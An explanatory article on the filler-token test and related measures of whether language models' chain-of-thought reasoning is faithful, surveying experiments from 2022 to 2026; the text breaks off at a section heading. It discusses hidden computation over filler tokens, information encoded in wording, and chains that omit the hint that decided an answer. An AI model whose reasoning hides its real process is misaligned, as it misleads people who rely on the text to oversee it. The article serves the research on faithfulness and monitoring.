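# The filler-token test of chain-of-thought faithfulness

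## What the test asks, and the 2023 experiment

The filler-token test is an experiment on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models tend to answer hard questions better when they write out some reasoning first. In the test, researchers replace that reasoning with meaningless symbols, such as dots, and check whether the model still does better than when it answers immediately. If it does, the words in the reasoning can't be the only thing that helped. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran the best-known version in 2023 and found that the dots gave no benefit.

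The question matters because many people want to use written reasoning to check on a model. A hospital might want to know why a model recommended a treatment, and a safety team might want to catch a model that is working toward something it shouldn't. Both would rely on the text to match what the model actually did.

### Why extra tokens could help

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. It writes one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A chain of thought (CoT) is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model imitated their format. This raised the accuracy of Google's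 PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%.

The obvious explanation is that the intermediate steps are useful. Once the model has written that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 balls, it can read the 6 and add it to another number. Another explanation comes from the transformer architecture, which almost all current language models use.

A transformer processes its input through a stack of layers. In each layer it computes one vector, a long list of numbers, for every token so far. An operation called attention lets the vector at each position draw on the vectors at earlier positions. The model then picks its next token using the last vector in the top layer. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) point out in *Think before you speak* that a model given K input tokens computes K vectors per layer before it chooses the next token, and that appending M more tokens raises this to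 K + M. For example, a model with 80 layers computes 4,800 vectors before answering a 60-token question. With 100 dots after the question, it computes 12,800.

Although the dots carry no information about the question, the vectors at their positions can, because attention lets the model compute a partial result from the question at those positions and use it at the answer position. Whether a model does this has to be tested. Goyal and colleagues point out that it might ignore the extra tokens, or that the tokens might obscure the useful signal and make the answer worse.

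A written chain of 100 tokens brings the same 8,000 extra vectors. (It also increases serial depth, the number of steps the model can compute one after another, because each token the model writes becomes part of its input.) So CoT may help because of the extra computation, regardless of what the words mean. The filler-token test is meant to check this hypothesis.

If the hypothesis were true, people could not rely on chains of thought to find out what a model is doing. The useful computation would be hidden in the model's internal states and absent from the text, so the chain would lack faithfulness. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) borrows its definition of faithfulness from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, under which reasoning is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Correct reasoning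 can therefore be unfaithful, as when a chain contains flawless algebra but the model got its answer some other way.

### A first try with dots

Wei and colleagues had already tested the extra-computation explanation in a small experiment. They prompted the model to write a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation that would solve the problem. They called this condition "variable compute only", since harder problems have longer equations and so get more dots.

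Using dots worked about as well as answering directly. LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), scored 6.5% on GSM8K with no reasoning, 6.4% with dots and 14.3% with a chain of thought. On three other sets of math word problems, it scored one or two points lower with dots than when answering directly. The gap between dots and reasoning was largest on two toy tasks. When the model had to take the last letter of each word in a name and join them, it scored 5.8% directly, 7.2% with dots and 77.5% with reasoning. When it had to track whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or hadn't flipped it, the figures were 49.0%, 50.7% and 99.6%.

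This is decent evidence, but the comparison was unfair because the row of dots was much shorter than the written reasoning. In the paper's opening example, about tennis balls, the equation is 5 + 6 = 11, which is ten characters long with the spaces, while the written reasoning is about twenty words long. Tokenizers also often merge several dots into one token, which would shorten the row further. Even if written reasoning helped only by adding computation, a row that short might not add enough.

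### The procedure

Lanham and colleagues presented their filler experiment as an extension of this one, with more tasks and a range of filler lengths. They used a 175-billion-parameter transformer that Anthropic had fine-tuned into a helpful assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly. They chose eight multiple-choice tasks on which they expected explicit reasoning to help.

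The researchers first collected real chains of thought. The prompt gave a question with its lettered options and opened the assistant's reply with "Let's think step by step". In one algebra question, 30% of a fictional people own a TV, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the task is to find the share of the whole population that has at least four. The model wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and chose option D. A second message then asked for the single most likely answer. The researchers wrote the start of the reply to that message themselves, stopping just before the letter, so they could read the probability the model gave to each option.

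They sampled 100 chains for each question, with some randomness so that the chains differed. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards.

Next, the researchers replaced the chain with copies of a single token, a space followed by three periods, and kept the rest of the prompt. For each question, they started with zero copies and added five at a time until the filler was as long as the longest of that question's 100 chains. They measured accuracy at each length. Zero copies is the no-CoT baseline, where the model has to answer at once. The filler gain at any other length is the accuracy at that length minus the baseline.

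This fixes the problem with the 2022 version. The longest filler gave the model at least as many extra positions as any chain of thought it had written for that question.

### The result

Accuracy didn't rise on any of the eight tasks, at any length. On TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA it fell slightly as the filler got longer.

To see how much this tells us, one needs to know how much the real reasoning had helped. Lanham and colleagues give these accuracies, in percent (they computed the differences before rounding):

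| Task | Content | Without CoT | With CoT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 28 | 43 | +15.32 |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from China's civil service exam | 42 | 43 | +1.02 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68 | 71 | +3.77 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 71 | 66 | −4.69 |
| TruthfulQA | Factual questions that invite misconceptions | 59 | 63 | +4.38 |
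| OpenBookQA | Elementary-school science | 82 | 84 | +2.71 |
| ARC (Challenge) | Grade-school science, harder set | 88 | 90 | +2.28 |
| ARC (Easy) | Grade-school science, easier set | 96 | 96 | +0.77 |

The hypothesis concerns why CoT improves accuracy, but on most of these tasks CoT hardly improves it. On ARC (Easy) the gain is less than one point, so the curve would have looked flat even if dots had reproduced all of it. On HellaSwag the reasoning made the model worse. On AQuA, CoT raised accuracy from 28%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, to 43%. Most of the evidence against the hypothesis therefore comes from AQuA, even though dots produced no gain on eight tasks.

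The other tasks do bear on whether this model can do anything useful with dots at all, which is a slightly different question. On LogiQA, it got 58% of the questions wrong without CoT. That left plenty of room for filler to help, even though reasoning barely did, but filler didn't help.

It's useful to have a number for how much of the CoT boost filler reproduces. Call it the share recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{filler accuracy} - \text{no-CoT accuracy}}{\text{CoT accuracy} - \text{no-CoT accuracy}}$$

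The numerator is the filler gain, and the denominator is the gain from real reasoning. A share of 1 would mean that dots do everything the words do. For AQuA, with filler accuracy equal to the baseline, it comes to

$$\frac{28 - 28}{43 - 28} = \frac{0}{15} = 0.$$

Had the model scored 33% with dots, the share would have been 5/15, or a third.

The ratio only makes sense where the denominator is large and positive. On ARC (Easy), a half-point change in filler accuracy, which could easily be noise, would move the ratio by 0.65. On HellaSwag the denominator is negative, so filler that lowered accuracy would produce a positive ratio.

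Even on AQuA, the zero is imprecise. The AQuA set that Wei and colleagues used has 254 questions. If the Anthropic experiment used the same set, the standard error on an accuracy of 28% is about 2.8 points, so a true filler gain of 3 points (a share of 0.2) would be hard to see by eye at any single length. Comparing the two conditions question by question would be more sensitive. The experiment makes it very unlikely that dots recover most of the boost on AQuA, but they could still recover a fifth of it.

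### What follows from the null result

Extra computation alone doesn't explain the boost, at least for this model on this sort of algebra problem. If it did, a run of dots as long as the chain should have produced the same boost, but the dots produced none. LaMDA's results with shorter rows of dots support the same conclusion.

The weak point is the first step, which assumes that the model could use dots the way it uses words. Lanham and colleagues themselves suggest that the slight drops on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA may have occurred because the filler was unlike the text the model was trained on. Few documents contain a question, then two hundred ellipses, then an answer. If such input slightly impairs the model, the measured filler gain is any benefit minus this harm, and a flat line could mean that a small benefit and a small harm cancelled out.

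Goyal and colleagues also suggest that an ordinary model may never have learned to use the delay. They tried 10 and 50 periods on a conventionally trained model with one billion parameters and saw no gain either. But when they inserted a pause token throughout training, models of the same size improved on most of the tasks they tested. On this reading, the 2023 result is partly due to how people had been training models.

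Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, also cautioned that the failure might not persist in larger models and that the benchmarks might not contain the kind of problem on which filler could help. Later results justified their caution about extrapolating. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found clear gains from filler in two newer models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found them in Qwen3-235B.

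A further gap would remain even if the null result had held for every model since. Lanham and colleagues write that their results suggest models don't use extra compute alone for "helpful but unstated reasoning", but they tested only unstated reasoning over dots. Suppose a model writes "Let me go through the options one by one" while its internal states at those positions carry out arithmetic unrelated to the sentence. If the model does this hidden arithmetic only over normal-looking text, replacing the sentence with dots removes the arithmetic too, and accuracy falls back to the baseline. Accuracy would also fall to the baseline if the model needed the words themselves, so the experiment can't distinguish the two cases. The first case is possible in principle. Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers to compute over dots, and argue from them that the tokens between question and answer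 needn't describe any of the computation that happens there.

The null result also doesn't show that the written reasoning is faithful. A chain's content can strongly affect the answer and still be a false account of how the model reached it. Lanham and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which Miles Turpin and others put examples in the prompt that nudged the model toward a particular option. The model's answers followed the nudge, but its chains of thought gave other reasons and didn't mention it. Replacing such a chain with dots might well change the answer, even though the chain is unfaithful.

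The paper presents none of its tests as conclusive evidence of faithfulness. Each aims to rule out one way for reasoning to be unfaithful, so the researchers ran the filler test alongside three others, in which they cut the chain short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. The absence of a large gain from filler only makes one kind of unfaithfulness less likely, though a large gain would have been a serious warning about this model. The paper also acknowledges that the researchers had no separate way to see the model's real reasoning, a limitation that more tests of this kind would not remove. They therefore could not compare a chain with the process it was supposed to describe, or know whether their list of possible failures was complete.

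## The companion tests and the score later made from filler replacement

The other three tests in the 2023 paper also alter the chain of thought and record what happens to the answer. Truncation and added mistakes test for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after arriving at its answer. Such reasoning can be sensible, but it doesn't affect the answer, so Lanham and colleagues see no strong reason to expect it to describe how the model got there. Paraphrasing tests for information hidden in the wording.

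### Truncation and added mistakes

In the truncation test, which the paper calls early answering, the researchers cut each chain after every sentence. A four-sentence chain gives five versions, from an empty one to the complete text. The model answered from each version, and the researchers recorded how often its answer matched the one it gave after the full chain. If the model already gives that answer after the first sentence, the remaining sentences had little effect on it.

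They summarized each task's results in one number, the area over the curve (AOC). The curve shows the share of matching answers as more of the chain is kept, and the AOC is the area between it and the 100% line. An AOC of 0 means that cutting the chain never changed the answer.

Take an invented set of 100 four-sentence chains. The model's answer matches its full-chain answer 40 times with no reasoning, 50 times after one sentence, 60 after two, 90 after three and 100 after four. With straight lines between these points, the area under the curve is

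$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{0.4+0.5}{2}+\frac{0.5+0.6}{2}+\frac{0.6+0.9}{2}+\frac{0.9+1.0}{2}\right)=0.675,$$

so the AOC is 1 − 0.675 = 0.325. Real chains vary in length, so Lanham and colleagues computed an AOC for each length and averaged them, giving common lengths more weight.

The second test corrupts the reasoning instead of truncating it. A language model without RLHF training rewrote one sentence of the chain to contain an error, and the original model then continued the chain and answered. In the question about TV ownership, the altered sentence gave 20% where the question had 24%. The model clearly used the altered chain, because it went on to calculate 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the chain or noticed the error and recovered. Some of the inserted sentences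 may also not have been plausible mistakes, since the researchers estimate only that at least 80% were.

The two tests rank the tasks almost identically:

| Task | AOC, truncation | AOC, added mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC (Challenge) | 0.05 | 0.11 |
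| ARC (Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Including the chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the bottom three tasks.

Lanham and colleagues found little correlation between a task's AOC and how much CoT improves accuracy on it. LogiQA has the second-highest AOC, although CoT raised accuracy there by only about one point. CoT lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, yet the AOC there is higher than on several tasks where CoT helped. The published figures give a correlation of about 0.7 between truncation AOC and accuracy gain, but this is entirely due to AQuA, and the correlation across the other seven tasks is about −0.1.

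This makes sense because reasoning can strongly affect a model's answers without making them more accurate. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed which option the model chose, but it moved the model away from the right option nearly as often as towards it.

### Paraphrasing

A chain could also influence the answer through something other than its meaning. Its punctuation or word choice might encode information that the model can use later but a human reader can't see. Lanham and colleagues suggest that RLHF could encourage this, for instance by rewarding correct answers while favoring short replies.

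To check, they had a language model reword the first part of each chain. This model didn't see the question, so it was unlikely to add anything that helped with the answer. The original model then completed the chain and answered. The researchers didn't reword whole chains, because the last sentences usually state the answer and any faithful rewording would repeat it.

Accuracy after paraphrasing closely matched the original for almost all tasks, however much of the chain was reworded. This is reassuring because it means hidden codes in the wording probably weren't an important source of the CoT boost. As with the filler tokens, most of the evidence comes from AQuA, because CoT improved accuracy little on the other tasks. The test also wouldn't detect information carried by the order of the steps, since rewording preserves that order.

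### Larger models and the objection about accuracy

Whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning in a given task may vary between models, so Lanham and colleagues compared models of several sizes, up to 175 billion parameters. To save computation, they used a simpler measure, the percentage of questions on which a model's answer differs with and without CoT. This is the truncation test with the whole chain removed.

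On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one, and on six it did so more often than any other size. The researchers suspect that the smaller models couldn't yet make use of CoT, while the largest could often answer without it. Results on addition problems, where they could control the difficulty, fit the second half of this explanation, since answers with and without CoT agreed more often as models grew and as the problems got easier. They concluded that "only models of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to produce faithful reasoning on a given task.

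Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, questioned whether this measure tracks faithfulness at all. They repeated the experiment on three families of open models. The chains of larger Llama 2 models scored as less faithful. The Pythia models showed the same V shape as Anthropic's, but with the turning point at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion.

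They then looked at why small models so often gave the same answer twice. Many of them simply favored a letter. A model that always picks A will pick A with or without reasoning, and the measure will count every one of its chains as post-hoc. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and measured how often the model chose the same letter anyway, without CoT. They divided the original unfaithfulness rate by this number:

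$$\text{normalized unfaithfulness} = \frac{\text{share of answers unchanged by CoT}}{\text{share of letters unchanged by shuffling}}$$

After the correction, the small models no longer looked unfaithful, and the V for Pythia became much shallower. Accuracy also accounted for 74% of the variation in normalized unfaithfulness (R² = 0.74). Bentham and colleagues argue that a measure so closely correlated with accuracy is too crude to capture faithfulness.

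The correction itself probably produces some of that correlation. A model that reliably answers correctly picks the same option after the options are shuffled. With four options, that option keeps its letter only about a quarter of the time, so the correction divides the model's score by roughly 0.25 and makes the model look very unfaithful. Before the correction, R² was only 0.025.

But there is a simpler reason to think that the objection is right for accurate models. An answer can differ between two conditions only if at least one of the two answers is wrong. If a model's accuracy is *a* in one condition and *b* in the other, then

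$$\text{share of answers that change} \le (1-a)+(1-b).$$

On ARC (Easy), the 175-billion-parameter model scored 96% both ways, so at most about 8% of its answers could change, however faithful its reasoning was. The same limit applies to any measure that counts changed answers.

### Filler replacement becomes a score

Later researchers turned filler replacement into a measure of this kind. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, list it among seven faithfulness metrics, with the rule that a chain is unfaithful if replacing it with ellipses leaves the answer unchanged. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, write the resulting answer-change score as

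$$\text{FT} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{\text{FT}} \neq \hat{y}_i\right],$$

where M is the number of questions, ŷᵢ is the model's answer to question i after its own chain, and ŷᵢ with the superscript FT is its answer after filler. The bracket counts 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. A score of 0.3 means that filler changed 30% of the answers, and a higher score counts as more faithful.

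Although papers usually credit this metric to Lanham and colleagues, it is a different test from the one they ran:

| | 2023 filler test | Answer-change score |
|---|---|---|
| Compares filler with | Answering at once | Answering after the real chain |
| Needs the correct answers | Yes | No |
| Sign of unfaithfulness | Filler raises accuracy | Filler leaves the answer unchanged |

The new version is convenient because it works on a single chain and doesn't require knowing the right answer. But either test can give a positive result when the other gives a negative one.

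Suppose a model is asked which gas plants take in for photosynthesis. It answers "carbon dioxide" immediately, after a row of dots, and after writing two sentences about photosynthesis. The model was right with and without the dots, so in the 2023 test this question adds nothing to the filler gain and gives no sign of hidden computation. The answer-change score counts the chain as unfaithful, because replacing it with dots did not change the answer. Yet the two sentences may describe exactly the knowledge the model used. Lanham and colleagues caution that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful.

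The same pattern appears across whole datasets. Wang and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B answered 92.2% of ARC-Easy questions correctly and had an answer-change score of 0.042, so filler changed 21 of its 500 answers. The 479 unchanged answers don't show that their chains misdescribed anything.

The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. If a model scores 20% on a hard task with no reasoning, 40% with dots and 80% with CoT, the dots recover a third of the boost from CoT, which would count as strong evidence of hidden computation in the 2023 test. But accuracy falls by 40 points when dots replace the chain, so at least 40% of the answers must change, giving an answer-change score of at least 0.40. That is almost ten times Llama's score on ARC-Easy, so the model looks comparatively faithful.

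The score now differs even more from the original experiment because some researchers use a single filler. Zaman and Srivastava found that one filler gives more reliable measurements than repeated ones, and in later work they replaced the entire chain with one "...". This gives the model almost no extra positions to compute over, so the condition is nearly the same as answering at once and can't test whether extra computation helps.

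### How well the score holds up

A faithfulness metric can be tested on chains of thought already known to be faithful or unfaithful. To make such pairs, Zaman and Srivastava edited one version of a model to represent Rihanna as a researcher and another to represent her as a lawyer. Both versions answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A good metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score, which random scoring would do half the time.

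They tried seven metrics, including filler replacement, truncation, added mistakes and paraphrasing, on four tasks of this kind. All seven often failed to beat the random baseline. Metrics that measured how much the answer's probability fell did better than those that recorded only whether the answer changed.

The filler score has trouble telling the two explanations in a pair apart because both accompany the same question and answer. Once a single "..." replaces either explanation, the two prompts are identical, so a yes-or-no score has to rate both explanations equally. A probability-based score can separate them, but only by how likely each intact explanation makes the answer, and the explanation that makes it more likely may not be the one that describes the model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues cite this benchmark as showing that the filler score is among the most reliable metrics.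 That ranking is weak support for the score, because the whole group struggles to beat chance.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, used human judgment as the standard instead. Two experts labeled more than 1,000 chains from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The benchmark includes the companion tests but not filler replacement. Cohen's kappa measures how well each test agrees with the experts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaged over the 16 combinations of model and dataset, kappa was about 0.20 for added mistakes, 0.14 for paraphrasing and 0.06 for truncation. The best single result was 0.54, for added mistakes on AQuA with Llama 3.1. Shen and colleagues explain that in mathematics each step tends to depend on the one before, so a corrupted step is more likely to matter.

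The paraphrasing figure doesn't evaluate the 2023 version of the test, because in FaithCoT-Bench the rewording may distort the meaning and an unchanged answer counts against the chain. The labels are also open to question. The experts couldn't see inside the models, so they relied on signs in the text, such as skipped steps and unexplained reversals. A fluent chain that had nothing to do with the model's computation could pass. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), which analyzes the same benchmark, reports a discrepancy in what the labels mean. Still, the experts' judgments suggest that they and the answer-change score measure different things. The experts called the chain faithful for 77% of correct answers and 48% of wrong ones, whereas the score is lowest where a model is right with or without reasoning.

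The score also gives different results from a popular test that, like the experiments by Turpin and others, puts a hint in the prompt, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer and its chain doesn't mention the hint, the chain counts as unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), at least 80% of chains failed this test in every setting. When the researchers replaced the failing chains with a single "..." and left the hint in the prompt, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so the filler rule counts those chains as faithful.

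Zaman and Srivastava take this as evidence that a chain can leave out the hint and still contribute to the model's answer. They call such chains incomplete. They seem right that the chain had an influence, since the hint alone wasn't enough to produce the answer in these cases. But the chain would still mislead someone who wants to know why the model answered as it did. Because a chain can pass the filler score while omitting the decisive reason, the score is seriously limited as a way to catch hidden motives.

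Another way to study a metric is to train a model to score well on it and see whether its scores on other metrics improve. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, sampled several chains of thought per question, scored them with one metric and trained the model to prefer the high-scoring ones. When they trained on a probability-based filler score, the scores on truncation, added mistakes and paraphrasing improved in 12 of 18 cases on OpenBookQA and 12 of 18 on LogiQA, compared with about 9 expected by chance on each.

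Filler training carried over better to a very different metric, which checks whether the answer changes when the knowledge behind a reasoning step is removed from the model's parameters. It produced roughly 80% of the improvement that came from training on that metric directly. The filler score therefore shares something with other measures, but they could all be sensitive to how much the model relies on its chain. Sun and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't testing whether any of the metrics is valid.

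*CASE* shows how much changing that reliance directly can raise the score. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models to follow their chains and blocked the answer from attending to the question, so that the answer had to come through the chain. On ARC-Easy, Llama's score rose from 0.042 to 0.636, and its accuracy rose slightly. Blocking attention without the fine-tuning already gave 0.610. This is close to what the setup would produce by construction, because a model that guessed among four options, with the question blocked and dots in place of the chain, would change about 75% of its answers. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the internal states at the chain's positions can still carry information from the question that the text doesn't show.

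One of its baseline results raises a separate concern about the filler score. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B had a filler score of 0.542 on ARC-Easy but a truncation AOC of only 0.021. After fine-tuning with a rival method, the filler score fell to 0.024, while accuracy and AOC barely changed. It's more likely that the dots had been disrupting the model's answers before fine-tuning than that the model had stopped relying on its reasoning. Such disruption, perhaps from broken formatting, inflates the score.

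The most informative use of the score so far may be only as a measure of reliance. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, gave four models the same exam questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. They expected the models to rely more on their reasoning in languages with little training text, where models are less able to recall the answer. They replaced every character of the chain of thought with a dot and measured how far the answer's probability fell and whether the answer changed.

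On questions that mostly require knowledge, such as those about medicine or world religions, models relied more on the chain in languages with less training text. On mathematics and logic they didn't, presumably because they had to work those answers out in any language. Of the four interventions Resck and colleagues tried, filler replacement showed this contrast most robustly, in 19 of 21 versions of the analysis. The evidence is limited despite the number of questions, since Swahili and Yoruba account for most of the range in training text, and only 35% of the Yoruba outputs were usable. But the pattern fits the model-size result from 2023, in which models that could answer without reasoning changed their answers less. Resck and colleagues note that their measures show whether the answer depends on the chain, not whether the chain reveals everything that influenced the answer.

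## Later filler experiments, from no gain to measurable gains

An informal follow-up at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, mostly matched the 2023 result later that year. Models wrote their own filler, such as a count to 20, before answering. OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2 did no better with it. GPT-4 gained about 10 percentage points on GSM8K, the set of math word problems, but at most a little on three other math tasks. The failures are weak evidence that filler doesn't help, since GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 often got the filler wrong, such as by skipping a number. GPT-4's gain was statistically solid, but there was no obvious reason for it to appear on that one task.

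### Math problems with a count as filler

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported clearer gains in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. Greenblatt tested 17 models on two sets of math problems. One set has 907 mostly easy competition problems, such as counting the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. The other has randomly generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations.

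Each prompt contained ten solved examples, an instruction to reply with only a number, the problem, and a count from 1 to N as filler, in that order. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also prefilled the reply (wrote its opening, "Answer:") so that the model had no room to reason first.

Some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Competition, no filler | Competition, count to 300 | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, count to 100 |
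|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 43.2 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 | 53.3 | 53.2 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 16.7 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Opus 4.5's gain of 5.8 points on the competition problems is very unlikely to be noise. If Greenblatt had used a different set of 907 problems for each condition, the standard error on the difference would have been about 2.3 points. But the model answered the same problems both times and mostly got the same ones right, so a paired test is much more precise. Under that test, the probability of such a large difference arising by chance is about 4 in 10 million.

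Most of the gain came from the first few tokens. Counting to 30 raised Opus 4.5 to 49.0% on the competition problems, and counting to 3,000 gave 50.2%, slightly less than counting to 300. The kind of filler made little difference for this model. Repeated dots gave 50%, and the dummy Latin text "lorem ipsum" gave 51%.

A commenter on the post pointed out that the model might just be reacting to the wording of the prompt, which described the filler as "extra space to process the problem". Greenblatt checked this with Opus 4.5. Deleting the description left accuracy at 50.4%, and calling the numbers "distractor tokens" left it at 51.1%. When the prompt mentioned filler but didn't include any, accuracy was 45.8%, about the same as the no-filler baseline. So the tokens themselves improved accuracy, at least for this model.

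Repeating the problem worked at least as well as counting. With five copies of each competition problem, Opus 4.5 scored 51.2%. Qwen3-235B, which gained little from counting, rose from 31.6% to 35.8%. Repeats also helped Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024. But a repeated problem isn't strictly filler, because it carries information about the question. Each token can attend only to earlier text, so the model processes the start of the first copy without access to the rest of the problem. Unlike dots, a second copy lets the model process the start again with the whole problem available. Gains from repeats therefore can't be attributed to extra positions alone.

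Gemini 3 Pro's fall from 53.2% to 31.8% on arithmetic is probably an artifact of the scoring, not evidence that filler can do harm. Greenblatt couldn't switch off this model's reasoning, so used prefilling to discourage it and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt notes in a follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), that Gemini models return reasoning much more often under some filler settings. If counting to 100 had this effect on the arithmetic problems, it would have lowered the score even if the model's arithmetic was no worse. Repeating the problem ten times raised the same model's score to 68.3%.

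### How much of the boost filler recovers

Greenblatt doesn't calculate the share recovered, which compares the filler gain with the gain from real reasoning, but the published figures are enough to do so. With 12,000 tokens for reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems. The share is then

$$\frac{51.0-45.2}{90.6-45.2}=\frac{5.8}{45.4}\approx 0.13.$$

Filler reproduces about 13% of the boost. This is consistent with the 2023 null result, because the AQuA results were too imprecise to rule out a share of that size.

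The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because the chains in 2023 averaged four sentences, while Opus 4.5 had room to try several approaches and check its work. Its filler gain would probably look larger compared with a four-sentence chain. Still, longer filler doesn't close the gap, since accuracy levels off at around 51%. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help* (Wang and Reid, 2026) avoids the problem of unfamiliar input by comparing shorter and longer chains that the same model wrote for the same question. It too concludes that content matters rather than length.

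### More models and more kinds of filler

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Vatsal Baherwani, Tom Goldstein and Ashwinee Panda extended the test to 13 models and 17 kinds of filler, including digits of pi, animal names and the word "pause" over and over. They used generated arithmetic like Greenblatt's and the multiplication of two four-digit numbers, with 1,000 problems each. Their prompts also contained ten worked examples. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, with a count from 1 to 100 as filler:

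| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
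| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

(An asterisk marks models that don't allow prefilling.)

Baherwani and colleagues' arithmetic results for Opus 4.5 are almost identical to Greenblatt's, which makes the model's gain of 11.2 points one of the best-supported findings in this area. Opus 4.6's gain of 30 points is much less certain. Without prefilling, the researchers couldn't stop this model from writing out its reasoning, so they discarded the responses in which it did. This removed roughly 90% of the responses when they asked for counting filler. The model tends to reason on harder problems, so the remaining 10% probably came mostly from easy ones.

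When Opus 4.5 was free to reason, it did so in 61% of responses, and its accuracy on the rest was 67.4%. With prefilling, which almost eliminated the reasoning, its accuracy was 57% to 58%. Dropping hard problems therefore accounted for about 10 points of apparent gain. Opus 4.6 lost an even larger share of its problems this way, so its true gain could be well below 30 points.

Opus 4.5 gained from almost all 17 fillers, and none of them lowered its accuracy. Qwen3-235B's gains depended more on the filler and the prompt. On multiplication, the fillers that helped it most without worked examples tended to help least with ten examples, and vice versa. Counting, for instance, raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9% in a run without examples, but lowered it from 70.3% to 67.9% with ten. The effects are small, and some of the changes in ranking may be noise, but they mean that a null result with one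 filler and one prompt doesn't show that a model can't benefit from filler.

Filler can also change accuracy for reasons unrelated to computation. When Baherwani and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own hardware, it solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems with ten examples and no filler. With animal names as filler, it solved almost none because it produced very long outputs instead of short answers, and there is no sign that it had lost the ability to multiply. Using Fibonacci numbers as filler raised its accuracy by 1.5 points. Filler could have less visible effects of this kind in other experiments, lowering the score by making a few answers unreadable or raising it by keeping the model to the expected format.

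One control suggests that Opus 4.5's gains depend on the filler tokens having access to the question. Repeating "pause" after a multiplication problem raised accuracy by 8.9 points, but putting the same tokens before the problem raised it by only 1.6. The two prompts are equally long and look equally strange, but tokens placed before the problem can't draw on it. If filler helped merely by making the prompt longer or more unusual, its position should matter much less.

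### Larger gains on other tasks

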